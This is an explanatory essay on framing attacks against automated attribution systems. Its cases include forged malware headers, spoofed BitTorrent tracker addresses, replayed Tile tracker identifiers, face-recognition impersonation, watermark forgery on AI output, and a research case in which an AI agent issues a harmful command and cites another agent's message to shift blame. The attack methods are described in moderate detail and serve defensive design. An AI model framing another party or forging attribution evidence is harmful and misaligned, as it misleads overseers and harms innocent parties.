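# Framing attacks on automated identification systems, and how to build attribution that resists them

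## What a framing attack is

A framing attack deliberately makes an automated system attribute something to an innocent party. The thing attributed may be a file, a message, a break-in or an identity, and the innocent party may be a person, an account holder, a company or an AI agent. An attribution system is any automated means of identifying who or what did, made or sent something. Face recognition is a familiar example. Copyright holders also run programs that look for file sharers, and security firms use software that compares new malware with old malware to work out who wrote it. Each of these systems can identify the wrong party by mistake, and an attacker can sometimes cause that mistake on purpose.

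Engineers have used the word "framing" for more than a decade. *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013) describes an attacker who tampers with some of the readings from an electricity grid so that the control centre's software for finding bad data identifies working meters as faulty and discards their readings. Much of the damage comes from this loss of good data.

### From signal to consequence

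An automated accusation has four steps. The system picks up a signal, such as a face in a video or a network address in a list. It compares the signal with its records and finds a match. A person or another program then treats the match as an attribution, concluding, for example, that a subscriber shared a film because the network address belongs to that subscriber. The final step is a consequence, which may be a warning letter, a closed account or an arrest.

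Tile, which had sold over 40 million Bluetooth trackers for keys and bags by September 2021, built all four steps into one product. Its Anti-Theft mode hides a tracker from the scan that people use to find unknown trackers near them, which helps owners of stolen bags but also helps stalkers. To deter stalkers, Tile requires users of the mode to register a government ID and a selfie and to accept a $1 million fine if a court convicts them of stalking with the device. The signal is the identifier that the tracker broadcasts, the match is a lookup in Tile's records, and the attribution is that the registered owner planted the tracker. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (Kumar, Raymaker and Specter, 2025) found that an attacker who could receive and send Bluetooth packets could frame an honest owner, as could whoever ran Tile's servers. The accusation can be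 false even when the lookup is correct, because a broadcast identifier shows only that some device broadcast it.

### Accident, evasion and framing

A framing attack is a deliberate act that makes an identification system name an innocent party. An evasion attack is also deliberate, but it stops the system from identifying the party responsible. A system can also misidentify someone by accident, because two people look alike or a record is out of date. Accidental face matches have led to wrongful arrests.

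Biometric standards already separate the two kinds of attack. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, uses to certify login technology, adopts a definition of attacks on a biometric sensor from the standards organisation ISO. Under that definition, the attacker's goal may be impersonation or "not being recognized".

Evading identification and framing someone can overlap. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021), a survey of software that infers a malware author from programming style, describes three attacks distinguished by Meng and colleagues. A programmer can remove every trace of style so that the software identifies nobody, imitate a chosen author so that it identifies that author, or try to make it identify any author but the programmer. In the third case, the programmer is trying to escape identification, but an innocent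 author may be blamed. According to the survey, most research in the field assumes that malware authors do not know an attribution system exists, and so does not consider any of these attacks.

### Why a low false match rate does not prevent framing

Most matching systems compute a similarity score, a number for how alike two items are, and report a match when the score passes a threshold. The false match rate is how often a system matches two different people or items when nobody is trying to fool it. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but makes the system fail more often to recognise the right person.

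Suppose a face recognition system scores pairs of pictures from 0 to 100 and declares a match above 80. Its makers test 10,000 pairs of different people, and one pair scores above 80, so the false match rate is 1 in 10,000. A man wants the system to record that Anna was at the door. If he shows his own face, his chance is about 1 in 10,000. If he holds up a good photograph of Anna, and the system cannot tell a photograph from a face, it compares Anna with Anna and the score may be 95. The test did not cover this because nobody in the 10,000 pairs was pretending to be someone else. Raising the threshold would not help much either, because it would exclude chance lookalikes before it excluded the photograph.

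Real tests work the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) ran on the order of ten billion comparisons between visa photographs of different people. It called them "fully zero-effort" because it paired people without regard even to sex or age. A buyer can use the results to choose the threshold for a target false match rate, which helps control accidental matches. According to the ISO definitions that the FIDO Alliance reproduces, however, comparisons of this kind, long known as "impostor trials", do not accurately model how a system behaves against real impostors.

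The rules for logging in to US government services set different limits for accidental matches and deliberate impersonation. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but this rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". For those attacks, fewer than 7 in 100 fakes that testers present to the sensor should get through, a limit 700 times as high. The guidelines also note that a face is not secret, since anyone can photograph it.

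So far the system has compared one person with one record, which is one-to-one matching. In one-to-many matching it searches a whole list. Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that one-to-one matching is a special case of one-to-many matching in which the list has only one name. Accidental matches become much more likely as the list grows. If each comparison has a false match rate *f* and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches somebody on a list of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% for a list of 100 people and about 63% for a list of 10,000. A framer who can imitate Anna well does not depend on those odds and mainly needs her to be on the list.

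### Signatures and watermarks

A digital signature relies on a secret instead of resemblance. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from a particular message or file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone changes the file or copies the signature onto another one. An attacker who has seen a thousand of Anna's signatures still cannot make a new one without her private key, whereas one good photograph of her face may be enough to fool a face recognition system. But a valid signature shows only which key was used. Identifying the person who signed is still an inference, because somebody may have stolen the key or tricked its owner into signing.

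A watermark is a hidden signal that the maker of an AI system places in the system's output so that a detector can later identify its source. Detectors commonly compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A detector with a very low false match rate on ordinary human writing may still flag a text in which an attacker has imitated the signal. This attack is called watermark forgery, or spoofing in papers on text, and its victim is the company whose system appears to have written the text.

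### The printers accused of piracy

In August 2007, researchers at the University of Washington were measuring BitTorrent, a network in which people download a file in pieces from one another. For each file, a server called a tracker gives out a list of the network addresses taking part. The researchers' machines repeatedly requested these lists, which caused them to be listed too, but they never uploaded or downloaded any of the files. Copyright holders still sent 122 takedown notices about these machines under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Such notices go to the internet provider, which often forwards them to the user.

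Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy report in *Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* that they first saw the complaints as an annoyance. They set out to attract more after realising that several enforcement agencies were treating the tracker's list as proof, without connecting to the accused machine to check whether it held the file.

In May 2008, the researchers tested whether a malicious user could exploit this against a third party. The attacker needed only to be able to contact a tracker, without access to the victim's device or the agencies' systems. Some trackers let a requester supply an address other than its own, a feature meant for people behind shared connections. The researchers supplied the addresses of devices they controlled, none of which had taken part in any file sharing. Three printers drew nine complaints in total, a desktop computer drew five,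 and a wireless access point drew four. The researchers also supplied two addresses with no device behind them. These drew no complaints, but two addresses are too few to show whether the agencies checked that a device was present.

Only 18 of the 281 complaints went to framed addresses. The others went to the machines that had sent the requests, and these were also false, because those machines hadn't shared anything either. The framed addresses appeared in only 5.2% of the groups of file sharers that the researchers watched, because most trackers ignored the supplied address. Piatek and colleagues think this is why framed addresses drew so few complaints, rather than any check by the agencies.

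The same weakness could implicate the wrong person by accident. Suppose Bob shares a film over a café's Wi-Fi and closes his laptop. Alice arrives, and the network gives her Bob's old address while the tracker still lists it. The complaint will list a time when Alice had the address.

The error came to light because the accused happened to be the people running the measurement, who knew exactly what their machines had done. A household that received the same letter might be just as certain but unable to prove it. Piatek and colleagues proposed downloading data from the suspect and verifying it before complaining. They estimated that this would take 10 to 100 times the network traffic, and it would still identify only a connection, which a neighbour may be using. University staff who read the complaints by hand caught some of the errors, but that safeguard was at risk. The median delay between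 observation and complaint fell from 49 hours in the 2007 batch to 21 hours in the 2008 batch, and more of the complaints came in a format that software could forward without anyone reading them.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware took down Wi-Fi, display screens and the website where visitors printed their tickets. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), by the security company Kaspersky, recounts that within days different research teams had attributed the malware, which became known as Olympic Destroyer, to Russia, China and North Korea.

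Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reviewed the evidence for each answer later that month. The file-erasing routine resembled one used by the Lazarus Group, hackers whom researchers link to North Korea. But much of the supposed Lazarus evidence was already in published reports, so an outsider could have copied it. Another firm had found that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, but that tool was built on an open-source program that anyone can download. Other features resembled those of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. Talos declined to name a culprit and cautioned against attribution based on software alone.

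Kaspersky's in-house system for comparing malware found the most persuasive clue in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into a finished program to list the tools used to build it. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, the header was a 100% match with known Lazarus components and overlapped with no other file, clean or malicious, known to the company. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but no secret key ties the header to its program, so anybody with a Lazarus sample could copy it.

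Some of the researchers doubted the match because Lazarus had no obvious motive and usually protected its programs more carefully. It used passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the code, while Olympic Destroyer contained its own password, "123". So the researchers checked the header by hand. According to a second Securelist post, the header listed the tools of Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. The researchers also found a later copy of the file-erasing component, apparently built in a hurry after the attack had begun, with a genuine header. They had noticed the match on 13 February but held off announcing a link to Lazarus, and in March they published their finding that the header was forged.

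In October 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The indictment alleges that the conspirators studied Lazarus samples in the months before the attack and wrote their code to mimic them. These are accusations, as the department noted in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*, and the law presumes the six innocent until proven guilty. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the UK government gave its own assessment that the GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, and added that the unit had posed as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones. John Demers, the US official who announced the charges, called the attempt to blame North Korea a failure in *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National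 Security John C. Demers*. It did eventually fail, but the planted clues misled people in the first days, and the formal charges came 32 months after the attack.

### Real attacks and research demonstrations

Attackers have planted false clues in malware in documented cases, and Olympic Destroyer was not the first. A year earlier, Kaspersky had reported that Lazarus itself left false clues pointing to Russia in attacks on banks, according to Securelist. A group responsible for many attacks can still be framed for one it did not carry out.

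In the printer experiment, researchers framed their own devices, but the complaints they drew were genuine. Researchers found the attack on Tile in a product on sale, and no victims have been reported. Kim and colleagues tested their attack on standard models of power grids. Attacks on systems that assign blame among AI agents are newer and also confined to research. *AUDITA* (2026) describes one in which an agent gives a harmful command and cites another agent's proper message as the reason, which draws the other agent into the chain of causes. It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of reported victims is, because a successful framing attack looks like a correct identification and so goes uncounted.

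Building or buying an attribution system starts with specifying who must be protected and from which attackers. The strongest goal is non-frameability, which means that no feasible attacker can produce evidence that implicates an honest party. The next step is to test the system with people who try to make it name a chosen victim. There is no sound basis for choosing between face matching, file comparisons, watermarks and signatures until both steps are done. The last step is to decide what a match justifies, before the first match comes in.

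## Specifying who must be protected, and from whom

Since a low false match rate does not prevent framing, a buyer has to ask for that protection separately. One sentence is enough, and the buyer can write it before choosing any technology:

> No [attacker] with [this access] can produce [evidence] that [whoever checks it] will accept as showing that [this party] did [this act], unless that party did it.

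Suppose a film studio plans to hide a different mark in every copy it sells so that it can trace leaks. The first draft of its security requirement might read: "No group of up to 20 customers, comparing their copies, can produce a file that a court will accept as showing that another customer leaked the film." This requirement rules out some ways of marking films. If the customers' lawyer replaces the group of customers with the studio, it rules out many more, because a studio that makes every marked copy can leak one and blame the customer who bought it.

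### The accused and the framers

The party who needs protection is usually a user of the system, but not always. The printers that drew piracy complaints in 2008 had never taken part in BitTorrent. The accused can also be the system's operator. Encrypted messaging services keep a directory of their users' encryption keys, and a dishonest service could show different versions of it to different people. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) presents a way for users to prove publicly that a service has done this. It also requires that users be unable to fabricate such a proof against an honest service, even if every user is malicious. The design is a first step, and it assumes that all users are always online.

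Possible framers differ mainly in what they can see and control:

- An outsider has no account and no secrets, only what the public can observe and send. The researchers who framed their own printers needed nothing more.
- Another user has a valid account and can study how the system treats it. This user may also have shared a device or a password with the victim.
- A group of users can pool their keys or compare their copies of a file.
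- The accuser supplies the evidence and may gain from it. A person who reports an abusive message is an accuser, and so is the studio that traces a leak.
- An insider works for the operator and can read its keys or change its records.
- The operator controls the whole system, and often also decides what happens to the accused.

Listing the insider and the operator separately is useful because they require different protections. An operator can restrain its staff with access logs and double approvals, but it controls those safeguards, so they don't protect a user it wants to frame. The list should also show which parties may work together, since a design that resists a dishonest accuser may fail if the accuser has an accomplice on the staff.

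### The non-frameability game

Cryptographers define such a requirement precisely as a game. A referee runs the honest parts of the system, and an attacker with a fixed set of powers tries to frame someone. The system is non-frameable if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning.

A recent example comes from Austria, which gives each resident a different identifier, or pseudonym, for each sector of government, so that offices in different sectors cannot easily combine their records. A central authority computes the pseudonyms and handles more than 2.5 billion requests a year. Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher (2026), in *bPk#*, propose letting residents compute their own pseudonyms, each with a mathematical proof that it is genuine. If someone could forge that proof, a false statement to a government office might lead back to an innocent resident. Their game runs as follows:

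1. The referee sets up the system, keeps the authority's master key secret and gives the attacker the public information.
2. The attacker tells the referee to create honest users and service providers, as many as the attacker likes, and sees their public keys.
3. The attacker picks any user and any provider and sees the pseudonym and proof that the user would produce for that provider. The referee notes each such pair.
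4. The attacker corrupts any users of their choice, which means learning those users' secret keys.
5. The attacker hands in a pseudonym and proof for some provider.
6. The referee verifies the proof and uses the master key to look up whom it identifies. The attacker wins if the proof is valid and identifies an uncorrupted user who never produced a pseudonym for that provider. A valid proof that identifies nobody in the system also wins.

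The attacker may take steps 2 to 4 in any order and repeat them, so the definition covers a conspiracy of every user but one.

Under the conditions in the last step, an attacker who holds Anna's key cannot win by framing her, because no verifier could tell the two of them apart. The game therefore does not cover people whose keys a thief has copied. The attacker also cannot win with a pseudonym for an office where Anna has already used hers. This means the definition does not cover someone who records her old pseudonym and proof and presents them again at the same office, so another part of the login has to prevent that.

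The condition for security is that, for every feasible attacker *A*,

Pr[*A* wins] ≤ ε(λ),

where λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and ε is a negligible function. "Feasible" means that the attacker's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. "Negligible" means that as *n* grows, ε(*n*) eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other fraction of this form, and stays below it. The function 1/2^*n* qualifies. It is smaller than 1/*n*^10, for example, from *n* = 59 onwards. At *n* = 128 it is about 3 in 10^39.

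A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 is not negligible in this sense, because longer keys would not reduce it. But the definition describes only how fast an attacker's chance of success shrinks as keys get longer, and a product's keys have one fixed length, so a buyer should also ask for the estimated chance at that length.

The powers a definition gives the attacker matter as much as its formula. In the Austrian game, the attacker can never corrupt the central authority, because the authority generates every user's secret key and could impersonate anyone. Krenn and colleagues chose central key generation deliberately, because residents need pseudonyms from birth, cannot opt out, and might lose a key that has to last a lifetime. The attacker also cannot corrupt service providers, because the only providers with secret keys are supposed to keep them in secure hardware. A supplier could therefore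 truthfully call this system non-frameable even though its operator could frame any resident.

### From colluding customers to dishonest sellers

Non-frameability developed partly from attempts to trace pirated copies. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, first presented in 1995, Boneh and Shaw studied distributors who hide a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each copy of a film or program. Customers who compare their copies can find where the marks differ and change them. They may only want to escape identification, but they may also be able to assemble someone else's mark.

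If four customers have copies marked 00, 01, 10 and 11, the holders of 01 and 10 can compare their copies and see that they differ in both places. They can then combine the first digit of 10 with the second digit of 01 to make 11, which frames the fourth customer. If the marks are instead 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, and Anna has the last one, the other three customers all have a 0 in the final place. Comparing their copies does not reveal that a digit is hidden there, and no mixture of those copies gives Anna's mark.

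Boneh and Shaw called codes with this property frameproof. *Frameproof Codes* (Blackburn, 2003) studies a version in which a group can assemble any mark by taking the digit in each place from one of its members' marks. The marks it can assemble this way are called its descendants. A code is frameproof against *c* colluders if no group of *c* or fewer has an outsider's mark among its descendants.

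The four-digit example meets this condition for groups of any size, but it needs one digit per customer, so a million customers would need a million hidden places. Shorter codes usually resist only smaller groups. The colluders can still produce 0000, which identifies nobody, so a frameproof code may prevent framing without preventing evasion. The hidden marks also have to survive copying and compression, and for watermarks on AI output, surviving edits can conflict with resisting forgery.

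All this assumes an honest seller. In ordinary fingerprinting, the seller makes every marked copy, so a leaked copy doesn't prove that the buyer leaked it. *Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) removed that assumption. In asymmetric schemes, the buyer and seller create the mark together, and only the buyer receives the finished copy (Megías and Qureshi, 2017, *Collusion-resistant and privacy-preserving P2P multimedia distribution based on recombined fingerprinting*). The seller learns part of the mark, which is enough to look up the buyer if the copy leaks but not enough to recreate the copy.

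This also helps honest sellers. A court has little reason to believe a seller's accusation if the seller could have made the leaked copy, so ruling out that possibility lets the copy serve as evidence. However, it makes the sale more complicated, and Megías and Qureshi describe the existing schemes as requiring heavy computation and bandwidth.

A specification should also cover what the accused must do. In an earlier scheme for anonymous purchases, an accused buyer had to take part in the trial to deny the charge. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000), in *Anonymous Fingerprinting with Direct Non-Repudiation*, considered this a disadvantage and proposed a scheme in which the seller's evidence is enough for an arbiter to decide. This is convenient for the seller, but it also matters to a buyer who has lost the old records or never hears about the trial.

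Group signatures give the same protection to people who sign messages. A member of a group, such as the staff of a company, signs on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that some member signed, but only a designated authority, the opener, can find out which one. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) gives definitions for groups that people can join over time. In its model, a separate authority admits members, and the opener must support each identification with a proof that anyone can check. Members hold secrets that neither authority knows, so non-frameability can hold even when both authorities are working with the attacker, a case the Austrian design assumes will not happen.

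### Why Tile's owners had no such protection

Tile's fine for convicted stalkers depends on identifying the owner of a hidden tracker. Kumar and colleagues defined framing resistance for such a scheme to mean that no attacker can provide convincing proof that an innocent user owns a tracker. Tile had not published a formal description of its protocol or of the attackers it should withstand, so the researchers reconstructed the protocol from the Android app and one widely sold model, the Tile Mate 2022.

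Activating a Tile tracker gives the tracker, the customer's phone and Tile's server the same secret key. The tracker uses the key to generate the identifiers it broadcasts, and changes them regularly to make the device harder for strangers to follow.

An outsider within Bluetooth range can record the identifiers and broadcast them again somewhere else, without knowing the key. Someone there who scans for hidden trackers will then see a tracker that may be miles away. A former partner may be able to do more, because Tile lets owners share a tracker with another account, which receives the key, and the key stays the same after the sharing ends. Tile itself has the key to every tracker and could generate anyone's identifiers. The researchers concluded this from how the protocol distributes keys. They had no access to Tile's servers and found no sign that the company had used this ability.

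The missing property was proof that a particular tracker was in a particular place at a particular time. The definition of framing resistance, read literally, does not quite require this. In the outsider's attack, the victim owns a tracker with the recorded identifier, but the claim that it was following someone is false. A requirement that specified the act as well as the party would cover this case.

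Kumar and colleagues list the competing networks of Apple, Google and Samsung as framing resistant. This is less to those companies' credit than it seems, because none of them tries to hold owners accountable in this way, so their networks produce no evidence against owners that a framer could forge.

Tile also did not specify what would count as evidence, who could obtain it or when it would be valid. It promised on one help page to identify owners in response to a court order, but users of Anti-Theft mode had to agree that Tile could share their information with the police at its discretion, without a subpoena.

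The researchers reported the problems in November 2024. Tile acknowledged them and discussed them until early February 2025, then stopped replying. Among other repairs, the researchers had suggested changing a tracker's key whenever its owner shares or transfers the tracker. If Tile also stopped reusing old identifiers, it could check whether a reported identifier was one that a genuine tracker would have broadcast at that moment. The researchers warned that this check would take a lot of computing. The check would make old recordings useless to an outsider, but it would not restrain Tile, which would still hold the keys.

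### Reports from encrypted chats

A messaging platform that cannot read its users' messages has a similar problem when Alice reports Bob for abuse, because Alice could have invented the message. Facebook introduced message franking to solve this. Bob's app attaches a commitment to each message, a short code that fits only that message but does not reveal it. The platform then uses its own secret key to compute an authentication code over the commitment and Bob's identity. If Alice reports the message, she reveals its text, and the platform checks that the text fits the commitment and that the authentication code is genuine.

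Alice can still mislead a moderator with real messages. Suppose she tells Bob about a loss, and his next message is a joke in reply to something she wrote earlier. If she leaves the earlier message out of her report, Bob appears to be mocking her loss. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) extends the check to whole conversations to prevent this. The platform counts the messages each person has sent and received, and includes the counts in its authentication codes. A moderator can then put the reported messages in order and see where any are missing. An earlier proposal relied on the chat apps to record the order, but Namavari and Ristenpart showed that a malicious app could falsify it.

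Their game gives the attacker control of both people's apps. The attacker wins with an accepted report that contradicts the platform's own record of the conversation, or with two accepted reports that contradict each other. They proved that

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Pr[forging an authentication code] + Pr[breaking a commitment].

Breaking a commitment here means finding two different messages that fit it. With standard cryptographic tools, both probabilities on the right are negligible. An outsider with a Bluetooth transmitter can frame a Tile owner by copying a signal, but framing Bob in a chat requires defeating cryptography that experts believe is sound.

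The platform is in much the same position as Tile, though. It holds the key for the authentication codes and also judges the reports, so it could frame anyone. The proof assumes that it will not. The difference is that Namavari and Ristenpart state this assumption, so a buyer can decide whether to accept it. They also leave one problem unsolved. Alice can include her own messages in a report only if Bob's app has acknowledged receiving them. If Bob's app refuses, her app can detect this and end the conversation, but she cannot prove the refusal to a moderator.

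### What protection costs in privacy and deniability

Without franking, Bob can deny having sent a message, and the platform cannot tell whether he or Alice is lying. Franking removes that option, whether he is a harasser or a confidential source whose contact has turned against him. How much deniability he loses depends on the cryptography. Checking an authentication code takes the same secret key as making one, so only the platform can check it, and outsiders cannot rule out that the platform made it up. If Bob's app used a digital signature instead, anyone could check it years later, as with signed logs of AI agents' messages. Namavari and Ristenpart's design also lets Alice limit what she reveals, by showing that a message existed and where it came in the conversation without disclosing its text.

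Tracing forwarded messages is more intrusive, because it exposes someone who may never have written to the person complaining. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) notes that under an earlier tracing scheme, a single complaint revealed who had first sent a message, so a government agent who received a leaked document could find the leaker. The paper's own system, FACTS, identifies the original sender only after many complaints, and works best when the required number is in the hundreds or more. It also guarantees that nobody can make an innocent person appear to be the sender.

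A large enough group can still complain about a harmless message and expose the person who sent it. The attribution is correct, so that person has not been framed, and a non-frameability requirement would not protect them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a human reviewer read the message before the platform acts.

Some systems avoid the problem by never identifying anyone. *TrollThrottle* (Esiyok, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2020) limits how many comments each person can post per day across participating news sites. It uses a relative of group signatures that has no opener, so even the organisation that admits users cannot tell who wrote a comment. This gives commenters strong protection and may be enough when the aim is to slow down paid propagandists, but it doesn't help a site that needs to find out who posted a threat.

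Tracker designers cannot avoid this choice as easily. Kumar and colleagues describe three requirements: strangers should not be able to follow an owner through the tracker's broadcasts, a stalking victim should be able to notice that the same tracker keeps turning up, and the authorities should be able to identify the right owner afterwards. No network on the market meets all three, and whether a single design can is an open research problem.

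### A specification to fill in

The table turns this section's opening sentence into questions and answers them for Namavari and Ristenpart's design. A buyer can replace these answers with those for another system. If a supplier cannot answer the question about trust, the buyer should assume that the operator can frame its users.

| Question | Example: reports of abuse in encrypted chats |
|---|---|
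| Who needs protection? | Anyone with an account on the platform |
| Who might frame them, and with what access? | The other people in the chat, using modified apps, and outsiders |
| Which attackers may work together? | Everyone in the chat, but not the platform |
| What must the evidence never falsely show? | That someone sent a message they did not send, or that messages came in a different order or with nothing left out |
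| Who checks the evidence? | The platform's moderators, with the platform's secret key |
| Whom does the design trust not to frame anyone? | The platform, including any staff who can use that key |
| What would a framer have to break? | The authentication code or the commitment |
| What can the accused do? | Disclose the missing messages; the check works without their help |
| What do users give up? | The ability to deny to the platform that they sent a reported message |

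## Testing face recognition against deliberate impersonation

A buyer of a face recognition system has to find out by experiment how often someone who is trying to pass for Anna succeeds. In an encrypted chat, a framer has to break the cryptography to fake a message from Bob. Face recognition does not rely on a secret, so a supplier cannot offer the same kind of proof that impersonation is hard.

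### From a face to a vector

Developers train a neural network on a large collection of photographs until it turns each picture of a face into a template, which is a vector of several hundred numbers. Two pictures of the same person should give vectors that lie close together, and pictures of different people should give vectors that lie far apart. Most current systems scale every vector to length 1 and compare two of them, *x* and *y*, by their cosine similarity:

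*s*(*x*, *y*) = *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … + *x*_d*y*_d

Here *d* is how many numbers each vector contains. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system compares *s* with its threshold.

Even a strict threshold leaves an attacker a lot of room. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the thresholds at which four open-source systems would have a false match rate of one in a million. The thresholds fell between 0.52 and 0.55, so two vectors can point almost 60 degrees apart and still count as the same person. Strangers' vectors rarely come that close by accident, but an attacker can deliberately produce one that does.

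Commercial services usually hide the vectors. Amazon's Rekognition returns a confidence score from 0 to 100, but Amazon does not publish the formula. The default threshold is 80, but Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement.

### Dodging and impersonation

Researchers divide attacks on face recognition into dodging and impersonation. Dodging is a form of evasion in which the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, or to identify them as anyone else. In impersonation, the attacker wants to be identified as one particular person, so only impersonation can frame someone on purpose.

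Dodging recognition is much easier than impersonating a chosen person, because any wrong answer will do. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, a study that Bedfordshire Police supported, Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026) digitally added printed-looking patches to pictures of people. On software that finds the same pedestrian across several cameras, the patches cut a standard measure of search accuracy from 90% to 0.4%. On a face recognition model, they produced a match to a chosen person 27% of the time. A headline figure for "attacks on face recognition" may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of framing.

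### The eyeglass frames of 2016

In the best-known early experiment, *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns and stuck them onto the front of ordinary eyeglass frames. Software had chosen the colours to make a neural network misidentify the wearer. The researchers had complete knowledge of the two networks they attacked while wearing the frames, one of which recognised 10 people and the other 143.

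Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and each dodged recognition in at least 80% of the images, although one needed larger frames against the smaller network. For impersonation, the researchers drew a target at random for each wearer and network. Four of the six impersonations worked in at least 87% of images. In one of these, the smaller network identified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich. The other two impersonations worked in about one in six images.

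The researchers then added a threshold. For the smaller network, they chose one that removed every accidental match in their test data while accepting the right person 92% of the time. The man still passed for Jovovich in 48% of images, and another wearer passed for a colleague in 75%. On the larger network, two impersonations still worked every time, while the success rate of both weak pairings fell to zero. The threshold helped, but the smaller network's false match rate of zero did not show that it could resist deliberate impersonation.

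The conditions favoured the attackers. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, and the networks had to distinguish between few people. Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without knowing its internal workings. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, but only with digitally edited images. The average number of queries needed ranged from 25 to 134, depending on the attacker and target.

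### Master faces

A master face is an artificial face that matches many different people. The idea relies on face templates being unevenly spread, so that a template in a crowded region is close to more people's templates than a random one is. Master faces alarmed people a few years ago, until follow-up studies found that they did no better than ordinary strangers' faces against modern systems.

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) revived the master face attack by giving the attacker access to the commercial service behind a face login. Many companies build their login on such a service and say publicly which one. Anyone can buy access to it and learn how its templates are distributed, without touching the company's own system. The attacker, who has no picture of the victim, then gets 5 to 30 attempts at the real login and sees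 only whether each one succeeds.

The researchers tested open-source systems and Amazon's service. With Amazon's threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five attempts with strangers' faces succeeded against 0.055% of the people in one collection of photographs, and five master faces succeeded against 0.158%. With 30 attempts, the rates rose to 0.33% for strangers' faces and 1.04% for master faces. The necessary access required a one-time payment of about $100.

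The largest improvement, 9.5 times the rate for strangers, came from an open-source system at a stricter threshold, where the success rate was still only 0.076%. Such multiples are unreliable because they rest on very few matches. In one of the strictest tests against Amazon, the result was one or two faces out of 10,572. The attack was also entirely digital, and the researchers did not try it on any company's live system. They suggest that services add random noise to their scores to make the templates harder to map, but they haven't tested this.

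Master faces are a poor way to frame Anna in particular, but they are better suited to framing whoever on the list happens to match, which becomes easier as the list grows.

### Passing a threshold of 99

Kim and colleagues gave their attacker different access, with no photograph of the target and no inside knowledge of the system. The attacker could submit 100 images of faces and see a score for how similar each one was to the target's stored template. Each score indicates how close a known face is to the template, so together they narrow down the template's position, much as distances from several towns narrow down a place on a map. A second network then produces a face that corresponds to that position.

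At a threshold of 99, the resulting faces passed Amazon's comparison for 93% to 97% of targets, depending on the collection of photographs. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded for less than 1%. On three open-source systems whose internals the attacker didn't know, each set to a false match rate of one in a million, the faces passed 33% to 89% of the time.

This is strong evidence that raising the threshold does not stop impersonation, but the access an attacker needs matters as much as the success rate. Someone who can submit image files and already has a good photograph of Anna can just submit that. The new attack is useful to someone who has no picture of her but can see the scores, such as an insider at the company that runs the system. Hiding the scores would stop outsiders, but some staff could still see them. The researchers submitted files directly and did not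 try to get a printed or displayed face past a camera.

The faces often look nothing like their targets to a human. The master faces built for Amazon's service looked like white men, yet they matched women and people of other races. A person who compares the submitted image with the accused may therefore notice a false match, if the system keeps the image.

### A reflection in front of the camera

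Pepper's Ghost is a nineteenth-century stage trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used this trick to lay one person's face over another's in front of a camera. The attacker needs a picture of the target, a screen and some glass, but no access to the recognition system.

The researchers tried the trick on five open-source face matchers and three anti-spoofing models, which check whether a live face is in front of the camera. The "attackers" were photographs on a laptop screen, which a good anti-spoofing model should reject, but the researchers counted them as genuine faces. The models accepted 90% to 95% of these frames as live before the researchers added any reflection, and 80% to 96% with a strong reflection. These results are better evidence of the three models' weakness than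 of the reflection's effect.

The trick was an unreliable way to impersonate a chosen person. With the matchers set to a false match rate of 5%, the intended target matched in fewer than 10% of frames. At 1%, the best result was about 7%. Both settings are very loose, since US government login rules allow only 1 in 10,000. However, each video has many frames, and one matcher matched the intended target at least once in 27 of 100 videos.

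On one matcher, up to 25% of frames matched someone who was neither the person in front of the camera nor the person in the reflection. This result is more worrying for innocent people, and a tester who counts only successful impersonations of the target would miss these matches.

### From a phone to a watchlist

A phone compares one face with one record, at arm's length, and limits the number of attempts. Many phones also check that the face is live, but *UiAs* (2026) reports that realistic three-dimensional masks of the owner unlocked phones and tablets from four manufacturers in 64% of attempts on average, and in 83% on the weakest device. Flat pictures failed, and making a mask requires the shape of the victim's face as well as its appearance. The average success rate is about nine times the 7% limit that NIST sets for fakes in government logins.

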